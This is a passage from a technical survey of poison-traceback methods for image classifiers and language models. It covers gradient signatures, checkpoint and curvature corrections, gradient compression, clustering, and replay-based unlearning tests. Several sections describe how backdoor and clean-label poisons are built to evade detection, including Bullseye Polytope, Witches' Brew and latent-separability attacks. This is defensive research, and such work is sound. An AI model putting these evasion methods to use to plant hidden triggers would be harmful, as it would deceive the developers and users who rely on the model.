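Accuracy barely changed, and the experiments on large models used 1% of the weights. The formula helps explain why so few weights are enough. The gradient consists of 1,000 scaled copies of the same activations, so even a 0.1% sample keeps, on average, one weight for each activation.

The test was also easy. The attacker poisoned a tenth of the 1.28 million images and gave them all one target label, while an ordinary ImageNet class has about 1,300 images. Poison therefore outnumbered the benign images of the target class by roughly 100 to 1, and flagging every image with the target label as poison would have given a precision of about 99%. A signature that contained little information beyond the predicted class could have produced this table, so it is weak evidence that 0.1% of the weights would be enough to find a few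 dozen clean-label poison samples in a class of thousands.

#### Going deeper into the network

Capturing information beyond $h$ requires gradients from earlier layers. These gradients depend on each layer's activations and on the error signal backpropagated to it. Going further back through the network takes more computation.

Reddy and colleagues measured this trade-off for language models, which are stacks of similar units called transformer blocks. They trained a model on mathematics problems and checked whether gradient similarity could predict which test problems it had learned to solve. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a newly solved problem ranks above one that was not newly solved, so 0.5 is chance. Using gradients from the last four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and cut the embedding time by more than 90%. Using two blocks gave only 0.65, and using six or eight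 was little better than using four. Embedding takes much less time with the last few blocks because the backward calculation can stop at the earliest selected block.

Four blocks may not suit every behaviour, since this test concerned learning mathematics rather than a hidden trigger. Even the best score was modest. Some other signatures for language models use the frequency content of gradients or differences in activations.

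### The checkpoint

Shan and colleagues compute every signature at the final parameters. This requires only the finished model, but it leaves out earlier stages of training, when the network was learning from samples it later fitted completely.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Their method, TracIn, estimates how far each use of a training sample $z$ lowered the loss on a test input $z'$. A training step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, so it lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole training run. The practical version adds it up over $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

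$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z', \theta_i)$$

A tracer can build a sample's signature by concatenating its gradients from all checkpoints, each multiplied by the square root of that checkpoint's learning rate, $\sqrt{\eta_i}$. The dot product of two signatures then equals the TracIn score between the two samples. Summing the gradients into a single vector would take less space, but a sample's early and late gradients would partly cancel if they pointed in opposite directions.

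Garima and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint affects the results. They mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked the training images using last-layer gradients at several checkpoints to find the mislabelled ones. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of them, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. An early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because the late gradients were small.

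The checkpoint version also gives identical samples the same score, because it evaluates them at the same parameters. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the step-by-step version usually gives them different scores, since they enter training at different times. Identical scores are essential for clustering, because copies of one poison sample should be grouped together.

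However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that gradients from a few selected checkpoints may give an inaccurate estimate. Each additional checkpoint also takes more storage and computing time, and the developer may not have kept the ones needed. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint.

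Gradients computed with the null label stay large at the end of training, which removes one reason for using earlier checkpoints, but security remains a reason to use them. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker can design poison whose gradients look ordinary in the finished model. The poison must still push the model towards the attacker's goal at some point during training to work, and a signature that covers several checkpoints is more likely to include that point.

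### Correcting for curvature

Gradients vary far more along some directions in parameter space than along others. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) assumes in its analysis of influence functions that the average squared gradient along a direction roughly equals the curvature of the loss there. High-curvature directions then dominate any distance between gradients, whether or not they are related to the poison.

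When two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, the squared difference between two random samples averages 200 along the steep direction and 2 along the flat one. If a third of the samples are poison and differ from the rest only by a shift of 3 along the flat direction, the shift adds 9 to the squared distance between a poison and a benign sample. This is small next to 200, so k-means will split the data along the steep direction and mix poison with benign samples. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its curvature reduces the steep direction's contribution from 200 to 2 and leaves the 9 unchanged, which makes the poison's shift the most prominent feature of the data.

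This correction requires the steep and flat directions of the Hessian $H$, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. EK-FAC makes this manageable by working on one layer at a time. For each layer, it computes one matrix describing how the incoming activations vary together and another describing how the backpropagated error signals vary together. Both matrices are fairly small, and their eigenvectors combine into approximate eigenvectors for the layer's part of $H$. A further pass over the data improves the estimate of the curvature along each eigenvector.

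Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, used EK-FAC to prepare gradients for grouping, although with a method that finds recurring directions instead of clusters. If $Q$ holds a layer's eigenvectors and $\lambda$ their curvatures, the corrected gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{Q^{\top} g}{\sqrt{\lambda + \epsilon}}$$

The correction uses a square root because a dot product multiplies two corrected gradients, which together divide by the full curvature, as the influence formula does. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents the division from inflating noise in nearly flat directions, but it also limits the correction. If $\epsilon$ is 1, a direction with curvature 100 keeps 99% of its fully corrected weight in the dot product, while one with curvature 0.01 keeps only about 1%.

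Rosser applied this to a language model with 2.2 million trainable parameters in 136 small modules. Keeping the 50 directions of highest curvature in each module left 6,800 numbers per sample. Rosser acknowledges that this discards information, and the loss could be serious for a traceback. A trigger that appears in a few hundred documents out of millions adds very little to the average curvature, so the direction that identifies it may be among those discarded.

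#### Whether the correction is worth the trouble

In *LoRIF*, which presents a method for storing gradients compactly, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared scores with and without the curvature correction. They retrained the language model GPT2-small (124 million parameters) on 100 random halves of its training data and measured the rank correlation between the actual effects on the model's outputs and the effects that the summed scores predicted. Plain dot products of compressed gradients reached a correlation of 0.06, the same gradients with the correction reached 0.31, and full EK-FAC reached 0.39. On OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters), they instead took one training step on the top-ranked samples and measured the rise in the probability of the model's response. The correction made a smaller difference there, increasing the rise from 0.41% to 0.55%.

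Reddy and colleagues dropped the correction in their simplified version because they only needed to rank samples. That reasoning is incomplete, since dividing by curvature can change the order of the samples as well as the size of their scores. Their results show that uncorrected gradients can still be useful, but the GPT2 comparison suggests that omitting the correction may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

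All of these tests measure how well a signature predicts effects on a particular output, not whether poison samples form a cluster. Nobody has compared corrected and uncorrected signatures inside the traceback loop, though the two-direction example gives a good reason to expect the correction to help there. Shan and colleagues obtained their results without the correction, using the null-label signature of a single classification layer.

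### Correcting for length

Even after these steps, some signatures may be much longer than others. Well-fitted samples have short training-label gradients, while a few outliers have very long ones. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* cites earlier work showing that such outliers receive exaggerated influence scores. In k-means, one extremely long signature can pull a cluster's centre towards itself.

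Dividing each gradient by its length solves this by keeping only its direction. In the three-class example, the training-label vector becomes $(-0.816, 0.408, 0.408)$ and the null-label vector becomes $(0.816, -0.408, -0.408)$, so the two differ only in sign. They are exact opposites here because the two wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, but the example shows that the null label and the length correction address much the same problem.

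Hammoudeh and Lowd applied the correction to every influence estimator that they had tried on the frogs, airplanes and handwritten zeros. All of them improved, by up to 25 times on a measure that combines precision and recall over the whole ranking. The best was a corrected TracIn, which they call GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z', \theta_i)}{\|\nabla L(z, \theta_i)\|\;\|\nabla L(z', \theta_i)\|}$$

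Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$ and no single checkpoint can dominate the sum.

A single correction for the whole gradient may not be enough, because layers contribute unequally to its length. In a network with a backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length on an attacked input. Any similarity in the other layers would hardly affect the comparison, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried dividing each layer's part of the gradient by its own length. In tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where they removed the top-ranked samples and retrained, this version usually found the most influential groups.

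The correction discards how strongly each sample affects the model, so a picture that barely changes the model counts as much as one that changes it a lot. When a gradient is close to zero, its direction may be mostly rounding error, and scaling it to full length turns that error into a signature. The null label largely avoids this problem for well-fitted samples, since their gradients are already long before the correction.

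### Compressing the signature

The full gradient of a large language model is too big to handle directly, unlike the gradient of a classification layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each sample's gradient takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a million samples would need 32,000 terabytes.

Park and colleagues shorten gradients with a random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a vector with far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this approximately preserves the distances between samples. The number of dimensions required depends on the number of samples and how much error the tracer accepts, not on the size of the model. In a standard version of the bound, about 11,800 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance among a million samples within 10%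 of its true value. Random projection suits k-means well because k-means uses only distances. It distorts all directions equally, so unlike Rosser's method it does not selectively remove rare directions, but the distortion can hide small differences between samples.

The random matrix itself then becomes the obstacle. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model down to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGRA, relies on the structure that appeared in the classification layer. For any linear layer in a language model, the gradient is a sum over the tokens $t$ of the text:

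$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

Here $x_t$ holds the activations entering the layer and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at its output, which in the classification layer was $p - q$. LoGRA shortens the two vectors separately, with small random matrices $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$, and multiplies them afterwards:

$$\tilde G = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}\,x_t)^{\top}$$

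The computer never has to build the full gradient, and the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

LoRIF further compresses the projected gradient $\tilde G$, a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix. It approximates $\tilde G$ by a product $uv^{\top}$ of two vectors and stores only the vectors. When $d_1 = d_2 = 32$, this reduces the numbers stored per layer from 1,024 to 64.

Storing the gradient as two vectors is exact for the classification layer of an image model, because that gradient is already a product of two vectors, $p - q$ and $h$. A language model's gradient is a sum over many tokens, so two vectors lose much of it. Li and colleagues found that in LoRIF the two vectors captured 30% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B.

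The scores fell less than these figures suggest. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF needed 81 gibibytes for 2.2 million samples and scored 0.50% on the one-step training test, while LoGRA needed 1,639 gibibytes and scored 0.55%. Li and colleagues then used some of the saved space for a larger projection. At 647 gibibytes the score rose to 0.99%, so a rough copy of a more detailed gradient worked better than an exact copy of a coarse one. Reddy and colleagues, in contrast, found that projection size made little difference in their mathematics test. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so anyone tracing a behaviour would have to check which applies.

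The table gives the arithmetic for one million samples at four bytes per number. The last two rows assume seven linear layers in each transformer block, as in many current models.

| Signature | Numbers per sample | Storage for one million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 32,000 TB |
| Whole ImageNet classification layer, 1,000 × 1,536 | 1.54 million | 6.1 TB |
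| Random 1% of that layer | 15,360 | 61 GB |
| Same layer stored as $p - q$ and $h$ | 2,536 | 10 GB |
| Random projection to 4,096 dimensions | 4,096 | 16 GB |
| Last four blocks, 32 × 32 projection per layer | 28,672 | 115 GB |
| Last four blocks, two vectors per layer | 1,792 | 7.2 GB |

Using five checkpoints instead of one would multiply every figure by five.

At these sizes, computing the gradients is a bigger burden than storing them. Li and colleagues needed about 68 hours on one graphics processor for the 2.2 million OLMo samples with either storage method. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 samples in about an hour on eight processors by stopping after four blocks and leaving out the curvature correction. Choe and colleagues estimate that one pass of gradients over a large language model's pretraining data often costs more than a million dollars.

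The most compact format complicates clustering because the pairs $(u, v)$ and $(-u, -v)$ describe the same gradient, since the minus signs cancel in the product, but k-means would treat them as points far apart. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying $u \cdot u'$ by $v \cdot v'$ in each layer and adding up the results, which gives the similarity of any two samples without rebuilding their gradients. However, k-means also needs the average of each cluster, which this method does not give and which is generally not a product of two vectors. Anyone who stores signatures this way must either rebuild the gradients in batches or choose a clustering method that needs only pairwise similarities.

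## Grouping the signatures into clusters

Once every sample has a signature, the tracer divides the samples into groups small enough to test. Shan and colleagues use k-means with two clusters in every round. Their training sets contain up to 2.6 million samples, so they use mini-batch k-means, which runs the algorithm on smaller batches of the data and combines the results. For the 2.6 million face photographs, splitting this work across five machines cut the time for a full traceback from 209 minutes to about 50.

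### Why two clusters are enough

Two clusters are enough even for a dataset with ten classes and some poison, because each round of clustering only has to produce one cluster without poison. The tracer can discard that cluster after a replay test, then cluster the remaining samples again.

Suppose that each signature is a single number, so the samples lie on a line, with 45 benign samples at 0, 45 benign samples at 10, and 10 poison samples at 13. K-means looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance between the samples and the centres of their clusters. A cut between 0 and 10 puts the centres at 0 and about 10.5, for a total of about 74. A cut between 10 and 13 would isolate the poison in one step, but the centres would be at 5 and 13, for a total of 2,250. K-means therefore cuts between 0 and 10. It does so even if its centres start at 10 and 13, because the first centre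 moves to 5 and the samples at 10 are then nearer to the second centre.

The cluster on the right now holds all the poison, but 82% of its samples are benign. Removing the cluster at 0 leaves the behaviour intact, so the tracer discards it. In the second round, k-means splits the remaining samples between 10 and 13, and the tracer discards the benign samples at 10 after the replay test, leaving only the poison. A cluster can be mostly benign when it first forms without harming the result, as long as the discarded clusters contain no poison, because the loop never brings a discarded sample back.

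Three clusters would have solved this example in one round, but someone tracing a behaviour doesn't know in advance how many groups the data contains. Using too many clusters may also split the poisoned samples across several clusters.

K-means gives little weight to small groups. For example, with 500 benign samples at 9, another 500 at 11 and 10 poison samples at 15, isolating the poison leaves a total squared distance of 1,000, while cutting between 9 and 11 leaves only about 157. Isolating the poison would be the better cut only if there were at least 72 poison samples. Here the tracer needs an extra round but loses no accuracy, because none of the samples at 9 are poison and the next round separates 11 from 15.

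Splitting the poison evenly between clusters is a more serious error. If the benign samples are at 0 and 10 again, with five poison samples at 4 and five at 6, k-means cuts at 5 and puts half of the poison in each cluster. If five poison samples are enough to sustain the behaviour, removing either cluster alone doesn't weaken it, so the replay test links neither cluster to the behaviour.

Real attacks can come close to this arrangement. Shan and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack that surrounds the target image with poison in the network's feature space. When they plotted the signatures in two dimensions, the poison lay in the gaps between benign clusters. The loop still recovered 96.8% of the poison on CIFAR-10, though it needed more rounds. The cuts did not divide the poison, possibly because it was separated from the benign clusters in dimensions the plot did not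 show.

### Other ways to form groups

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree of groups. The usual version starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, so a small, tight group can survive as a separate branch. GraCeFul, a backdoor filter for language models, groups its gradients this way. Hierarchical clustering can work from pairwise similarities alone, which suits signatures in LoRIF's two-vector format, but the number of pairs is a problem. There are 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 samples and 500 billion among a million, and storing the similarities for a million samples would take two terabytes at four bytes each. The traceback loop also builds a tree, but from the top down, and it stops splitting a branch as soon as the replay test clears it.

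A Gaussian mixture treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped groups, each with its own size and spread. K-means puts the boundary halfway between two centres, whereas a mixture can move it towards a small, compact group. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, used a mixture of two groups to find backdoor samples in CIFAR-10. They worked with gradients of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, which do not measure an effect on the parameters. In a poisoned class, the main direction in which these gradients varied looked like the trigger. They scored each image along that direction and fitted the mixture to the scores.

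In each of 18 tests, 10% of one class was poisoned and relabelled as another. The trigger was a faint picture laid over the whole image in half of the tests and a single coloured pixel in the other half. The method found between 84% and 100% of the poison and cleared at least 96.8% of the clean images. Activation clustering found between 6% and 97% of the poison in the same tests. The comparison doesn't show that mixtures are better than k-means, because the two methods also clustered different vectors.

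Chan and Ong also measured how far apart the two fitted groups were in each class. A clean class tends to give two similar groups, because the mixture has split a single group. The poisoned class had the widest separation in all 18 tests. A tracer could use a similar check to see whether a split reflects two real groups, although the traceback loop uses the replay test for this.

#### Clustering by what helps the model learn

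Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, do without signatures altogether. They group samples by whether training on some of them improves the model's accuracy on the others. Let $S$ and $T$ be two sets of samples. Train a model on a random fraction of $S \cup T$, typically a quarter or a half, and let $\epsilon(S \mid T)$ be its expected error on $S$. Let $\epsilon(S)$ be the same error when $T$ is empty. Then $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if

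$$\epsilon(S) \le \epsilon(S \mid T)$$

This means that adding $T$ to the pool does not help the model learn $S$. For example, pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits should not help a network recognise ordinary stop signs, and ordinary stop signs should not help it learn the false label.

Jin and colleagues assumed that every part of the poison is incompatible with every part of the clean data, and the reverse. They considered the subsets of the data from which the model generalises to the whole subset with the lowest error, and proved that the smallest of these must be either all poison or all clean. If such subsets could be found, removing them one by one would divide the whole dataset into pure groups.

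Finding the groups exactly would require training on too many subsets, so Jin and colleagues approximate. They train on a random part of the data, keep the samples with the lowest loss, and repeat with fewer and fewer samples until a small group remains. They set that group aside and start again on the rest. Finally, they train one model on each group and use it to vote on the other groups. A group counts as clean if most of it is classified correctly by models whose own groups together make up more than half of the data. This assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned.

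The method was tested on 165 combinations of attack, trigger and classes in CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. After the suspect groups were removed and the model was retrained, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in 134 of them. The method worked better with less poison, meeting that 1% threshold in 50 of 55 cases when 5% of the attacked class was poisoned and in 36 of 55 at 20%. It was weakest against small images, such as a peace sign, pasted onto CIFAR-10 pictures, where it met the threshold in 12 of 24 cases. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%.

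Jin and colleagues also measured the property directly on CIFAR-10, and adding poison lowered accuracy on clean data in every poisoned dataset they tested. The property may not hold for every attack, because in *Homeopathic Learning* the poison had no effect without clean data beside it. It is also a poor fit for unwanted behaviour that comes from ordinary data, since there is no reason to expect that data to be incompatible with the rest. Training a new model for every group also takes far more computation than clustering gradients that the tracer has already computed.

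### Sparse dictionaries and Gradient Atoms

The methods so far assign each sample to only one group. But a language model may learn several things from one training document, such as how to write code and how to format a list. A sparse dictionary allows for this by representing each gradient as a mixture of a few recurring directions.

Rosser calls these directions atoms. The method starts from the curvature-corrected gradients $\hat g_i$, scales each to length 1, and looks for $K$ atoms $d_1, \dots, d_K$ such that

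$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

A penalty on the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ forces most of them to zero, so each document uses only a few atoms. The documents with non-zero coefficients for an atom form a group, and one document can belong to several groups. The method does not require an event, and Rosser aimed to find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs and extracted 500 atoms from the gradients. To measure whether an atom's documents belonged together, Rosser took the 20 documents that used it most and averaged the cosine similarity between their uncompressed gradients. This coherence score exceeded 0.1 for only 43 of the 500 atoms and 0.5 for only 5. Rosser regards most atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

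The top five atoms corresponded to recognisable tasks: short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). They grouped documents by task rather than by subject, so a history question could be grouped with a science question. Some tasks had several atoms in the top 50, with three for grammar correction and five for code.

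The result depends on the strength of the penalty. With a penalty ten times weaker, a typical atom covered about 2,500 documents, half the dataset, and only about 20 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. With a penalty ten times stronger, every coefficient was zero, so there were no groups.

#### Steering with the atoms

An atom is a direction in parameter space, so Rosser could add it to the model's parameters or subtract it and see what changed. For each of five atoms, Rosser wrote 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and tried adding and subtracting the atom at five strengths. The table gives the share of answers that showed the behaviour.

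| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Rosser writes that all five behaviours could be suppressed to near zero, but code fell only to 28%. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect despite its low coherence, so an atom can matter even if its documents look only loosely related. Suppression is weaker evidence than amplification because a damaged model will stop doing many things, and the yes-or-no atom did make the model incoherent at high strengths. Such damage is less likely to explain the rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94%.

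These experiments show that directions found in the training gradients can control behaviour, but not that removing an atom's documents and retraining would have the same effect, which a traceback has to establish. Rosser did not look for poison, and notes that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours. A tracer could still subtract each atom from the model, replay the event, and examine the documents behind any atom whose subtraction weakened the behaviour.

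### Whether gradient clusters match what samples teach

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) report a similar result in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They took solutions to mathematics problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and computed the gradient of each solution on a third, smaller model. They then shortened the gradients by random projection and clustered them. The clusters matched the true source of the solutions with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.7%.

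Wu and colleagues then used the clusters to train models that could solve a problem in either style on request. These models did nearly as well as models trained with the true source labels, so the few errors in the clusters made little difference. But the two sources had distinct styles, which probably affected every line of a solution. A backdoor trigger may be one phrase in a few hundred documents, and this test doesn't show that clustering would find it.

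According to Rosser, *GradientSpace* (2025) also groups training data by gradients. It compresses the gradients, applies k-means to find "latent skills", and trains a specialised part of the model on each cluster. This is a sensible use of gradient clusters, but they only have to be useful for training and don't have to identify causes.

In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) divided programming exercises into four clusters and checked a random 400 exercises by hand. They named each cluster after its most common kind of task, such as algorithms or database queries, and found that 328 of the 400 (82%) fitted their cluster's name, with rates from 77.5% to 93.6% across the clusters. They chose the names after seeing the samples, which makes a good match easier to get. The signatures were also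 approximations, built from the model's final internal features and its confidence in each correct token, so they may have grouped the exercises more by content than by effect on the parameters.

Kim and colleagues compared the clusters with actual gradients. Samples in the same cluster had more similar gradients on average than samples in different clusters, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.046).

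To keep the clusters balanced, they also capped each one at 1.5 times the average size, or 75% of the data when there are two clusters. A tracer should avoid this cap. In the second round of the first line example, benign samples make up 82% of what remains, so the cap would force at least four of them into the poison cluster.

### Whether the poison separates from benign data

All of this is evidence that gradients group samples by task or style. The traceback loop relies on a more specific grouping, in which poison samples lie closer to one another than to benign samples. Consistent with this, Shan and colleagues found that poison samples lay closer to their own centre than to the benign one, though by a smaller margin for the eyeglasses backdoor than for BadNets.

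They also tested whether an attacker could disguise the poison, by adjusting the poison images in a face-recognition backdoor so that their signatures moved towards the nearest benign ones. When the average distance fell from 434.5 to 110.3, the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the precision of the traceback was still 95.9%. The attack stopped working at a distance of 59.0. The Bullseye Polytope attack showed the same pattern. This suggests that poison has to push the parameters in an unusual direction to be effective, so making its signatures look benign weakens the attack. The tests don't prove this, because a cleverer attacker might find poison that these adjustments missed.

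#### Attacks that mix poison with benign data

TaCT's poison samples overlap with benign samples in the network's activations, but the attack lowered the precision and recall of the traceback by less than 4%. Since the last-layer signature adds no information to the activations that enter that layer, those activations must still have contained some differences between poison and benign samples.

Qi and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), designed attacks to remove such differences. Alongside the usual poison, they added images that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network could then no longer rely on the trigger alone to predict the attacker's label, and the internal features of poison and benign samples overlapped. Defences that relied on separation, including activation clustering and spectral signatures,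 largely failed. The last-layer signature depends on the same features, so these attacks would be a hard test for the traceback loop, but Shan and colleagues did not try them.

#### Poison samples that are isolated from one another

Poison can also differ from benign data without forming a group. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched for the smallest subset of the poison that still made an attack succeed, and called its members effective. They tested several targeted attacks, including Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope. When Witches' Brew attacked a network trained from scratch, only about 8% of 500 poison images were effective. When Bullseye Polytope attacked a network whose earlier layers were already trained and fixed, about 90% of the poison was effective.

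The gradients of the effective images moved away from their own class and towards the gradient of the target image, but did not resemble one another. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having built each image from a different photograph. The ineffective images stayed in larger clusters within their class.

Their defence, EPIC, uses this isolation. At intervals during training, it picks representative samples from each class and assigns every other sample to the representative with the nearest gradient. It then drops any representative to which no other sample was assigned. This cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95% to 90%. For Bullseye Polytope, the success rate fell from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy.

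Shan and colleagues reported 99.7% precision and 96.8% recall for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, with almost the same limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. K-means would have great difficulty finding the effective poison if it were just as isolated in the signatures they cluster. Suppose that 40 poison samples each lie at distance $d$ from the centre of a much larger benign group. If they are all in the same place, giving them their own cluster lowers the total squared distance by about $40d^2$. If they lie in 40 perpendicular directions, the same split lowers it by only about $d^2$, no more than separating a single sample would. Almost any variation among the benign samples would then produce a better split.

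#### How the checkpoint may explain the difference

Yang and colleagues examined gradients during training, while Shan and colleagues examined them afterwards. The poison samples' gradients may have become more alike in between. Yang and colleagues found that the effective poison images' gradients became more similar to the target's as training went on. If each has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the target's gradient, and their remaining components are orthogonal to one another, then any two have a similarity of $c^2$. When $c$ is 0.3, this is 0.09 and the poison samples look unrelated. When $c$ is 0.9, it is 0.81 and they form a clear group.

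The two teams also used different gradients. EPIC computes gradients with the training label, and these shrink once the network has fitted a sample. With the null label, all samples that the network confidently puts in the same class share a large part of their gradient, which makes the gradients of poison with the same label more similar. Neither team compared both kinds of gradient on the same poison throughout training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the checkpoint and how much from the label.

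A tracer with high recall may also have missed many of the effective images. If these are only 8% of the poison, it could miss all of them and still reach a recall of 92%. Shan and colleagues' recall of 96.8% is too high for them to have missed every one, but the attack may not have needed most of the samples they recovered. Those samples still matter to an investigator because the same attacker inserted them.

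The choice of checkpoint can't explain the TaCT result, since the activations and signatures both came from the finished network. It does complicate the advice to build signatures from several checkpoints. Early gradients can expose poison that looks ordinary at the end of training, but with an attack like Witches' Brew they may also add the differences that keep the poison samples from clustering together. A tracer with saved checkpoints could cluster the early and late gradients separately and replay the event for the clusters from each.

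## Testing whether a cluster is responsible

K-means gives the tracer two clusters but no indication of which one caused the event, if either did. Shan and colleagues find out by removing one cluster's effect from the model and measuring the loss on the event again. Let $F$ be the original model, trained on the full dataset $D$, and let $F^-$ be the model without the cluster $D_1$. The cluster is innocent if

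$$\ell(F^-(x_a),\, y_a) \;\le\; \ell(F(x_a),\, y_a)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y_a$ is the unwanted output. If the loss stays the same or falls, the model is at least as confident in the unwanted output as before, so the behaviour did not need the cluster. If the loss rises, the cluster remains under suspicion.

The test is easy to get backwards, because a lower loss means higher confidence. The paper makes this mistake in the sentence beside the formula, which describes an innocent cluster as one whose removal "does not increase the attack confidence level". According to the formula, removing an innocent cluster must not decrease that confidence, and the paper's measurements are consistent with this. Evan Rose, who led a university seminar on the method in 2023, also gave a rule that matches the formula, saying that a cluster is benign if the loss on the event decreases.

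Removing innocent data can raise a classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, because those data often counteract the poisoned samples. Ordinary stop signs teach a classifier to associate their shape with "stop", so without them the Post-it more easily changes the classification.

A cluster judged innocent because removing it does not raise the loss may still contain poison. Strictly, the result indicates only that poison makes up at least as large a share of the remaining data as before, which Shan and colleagues prove under idealised assumptions. For example, if 5,000 of 50,000 samples are poison and a cluster of 20,000 contains 200 of them, removing the cluster raises the poison share of the data from 10% to 16%. The test could therefore clear the cluster and permanently miss those 200 samples. Shan and colleagues report that in practice the clusters they cleared contained only benign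 samples.

### Why a yes-or-no answer is enough

The replay test only has to get the sign of a cluster's effect right, whereas a contribution score also has to get the size right, which is difficult when samples act as a group. If the removal step produced a tenth of the true rise in loss, a score based on it would be badly wrong, but the test would still give the right result. The loop also doesn't have to rank the clusters or divide responsibility between them, since it makes progress whenever it can rule one out.

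Measuring the loss is a more sensitive test than checking whether the model still gives the unwanted label. If removing half of the poison lowers the model's confidence from 91% to 80%, the label is unchanged but the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.22. The test can therefore still detect a responsible cluster when k-means has split the poison between two clusters. It fails if the poison is so redundant that the remaining half keeps the confidence just as high.

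### Functional unlearning

The most direct way to obtain $F^-$ is to retrain the model from scratch without the cluster, which would take too long to do for every cluster in every round. Unlearning methods designed for privacy law come with provable guarantees, but they require heavy computation and get worse as the number of removed samples grows. A tracer may need to remove tens of thousands at once. Shan and colleagues therefore gave up the guarantee and fine-tune a copy of the original model to minimise

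$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_1} \ell(F(x),\, \text{null}) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \setminus D_1} \ell(F(x),\, y)$$

The first sum is over the samples in the cluster being tested. It is smallest when the model's output on each sample matches the null label. With ten classes, this minimum is about 2.30 per sample, which is the loss on a label that the model gives a probability of 10%.

The second sum runs over the rest of the training data with the original labels, and it keeps the model from forgetting everything else. It includes the clusters the tracer has already discarded, because each test starts from the original model and the full dataset. Errors in one round's unlearning therefore don't carry over into the next.

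The second sum also helps the test distinguish a benign cluster from the poison. If the cluster under test is benign, the second sum includes the poison with its false labels, so fine-tuning continues to teach the unwanted behaviour. If the cluster is the poison, the second sum contains only benign samples, which move the event back towards its correct class.

The two sums are unweighted, so their balance depends on the size of the cluster. If the cluster holds 45,000 of 50,000 samples, nine tenths of the terms push the model towards uninformative predictions. The copy may then be a poor classifier. Shan and colleagues accept this because their test concerns only the event, not ordinary accuracy.

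#### The measured losses

Shan and colleagues report the average loss on the event for two attacks on CIFAR-10, BadNets and Bullseye Polytope. The percentages are these losses converted to probabilities of the unwanted output.

| Model | BadNets | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 (91%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Without an innocent cluster | 0.02 (98%) | 0.39 (68%) |
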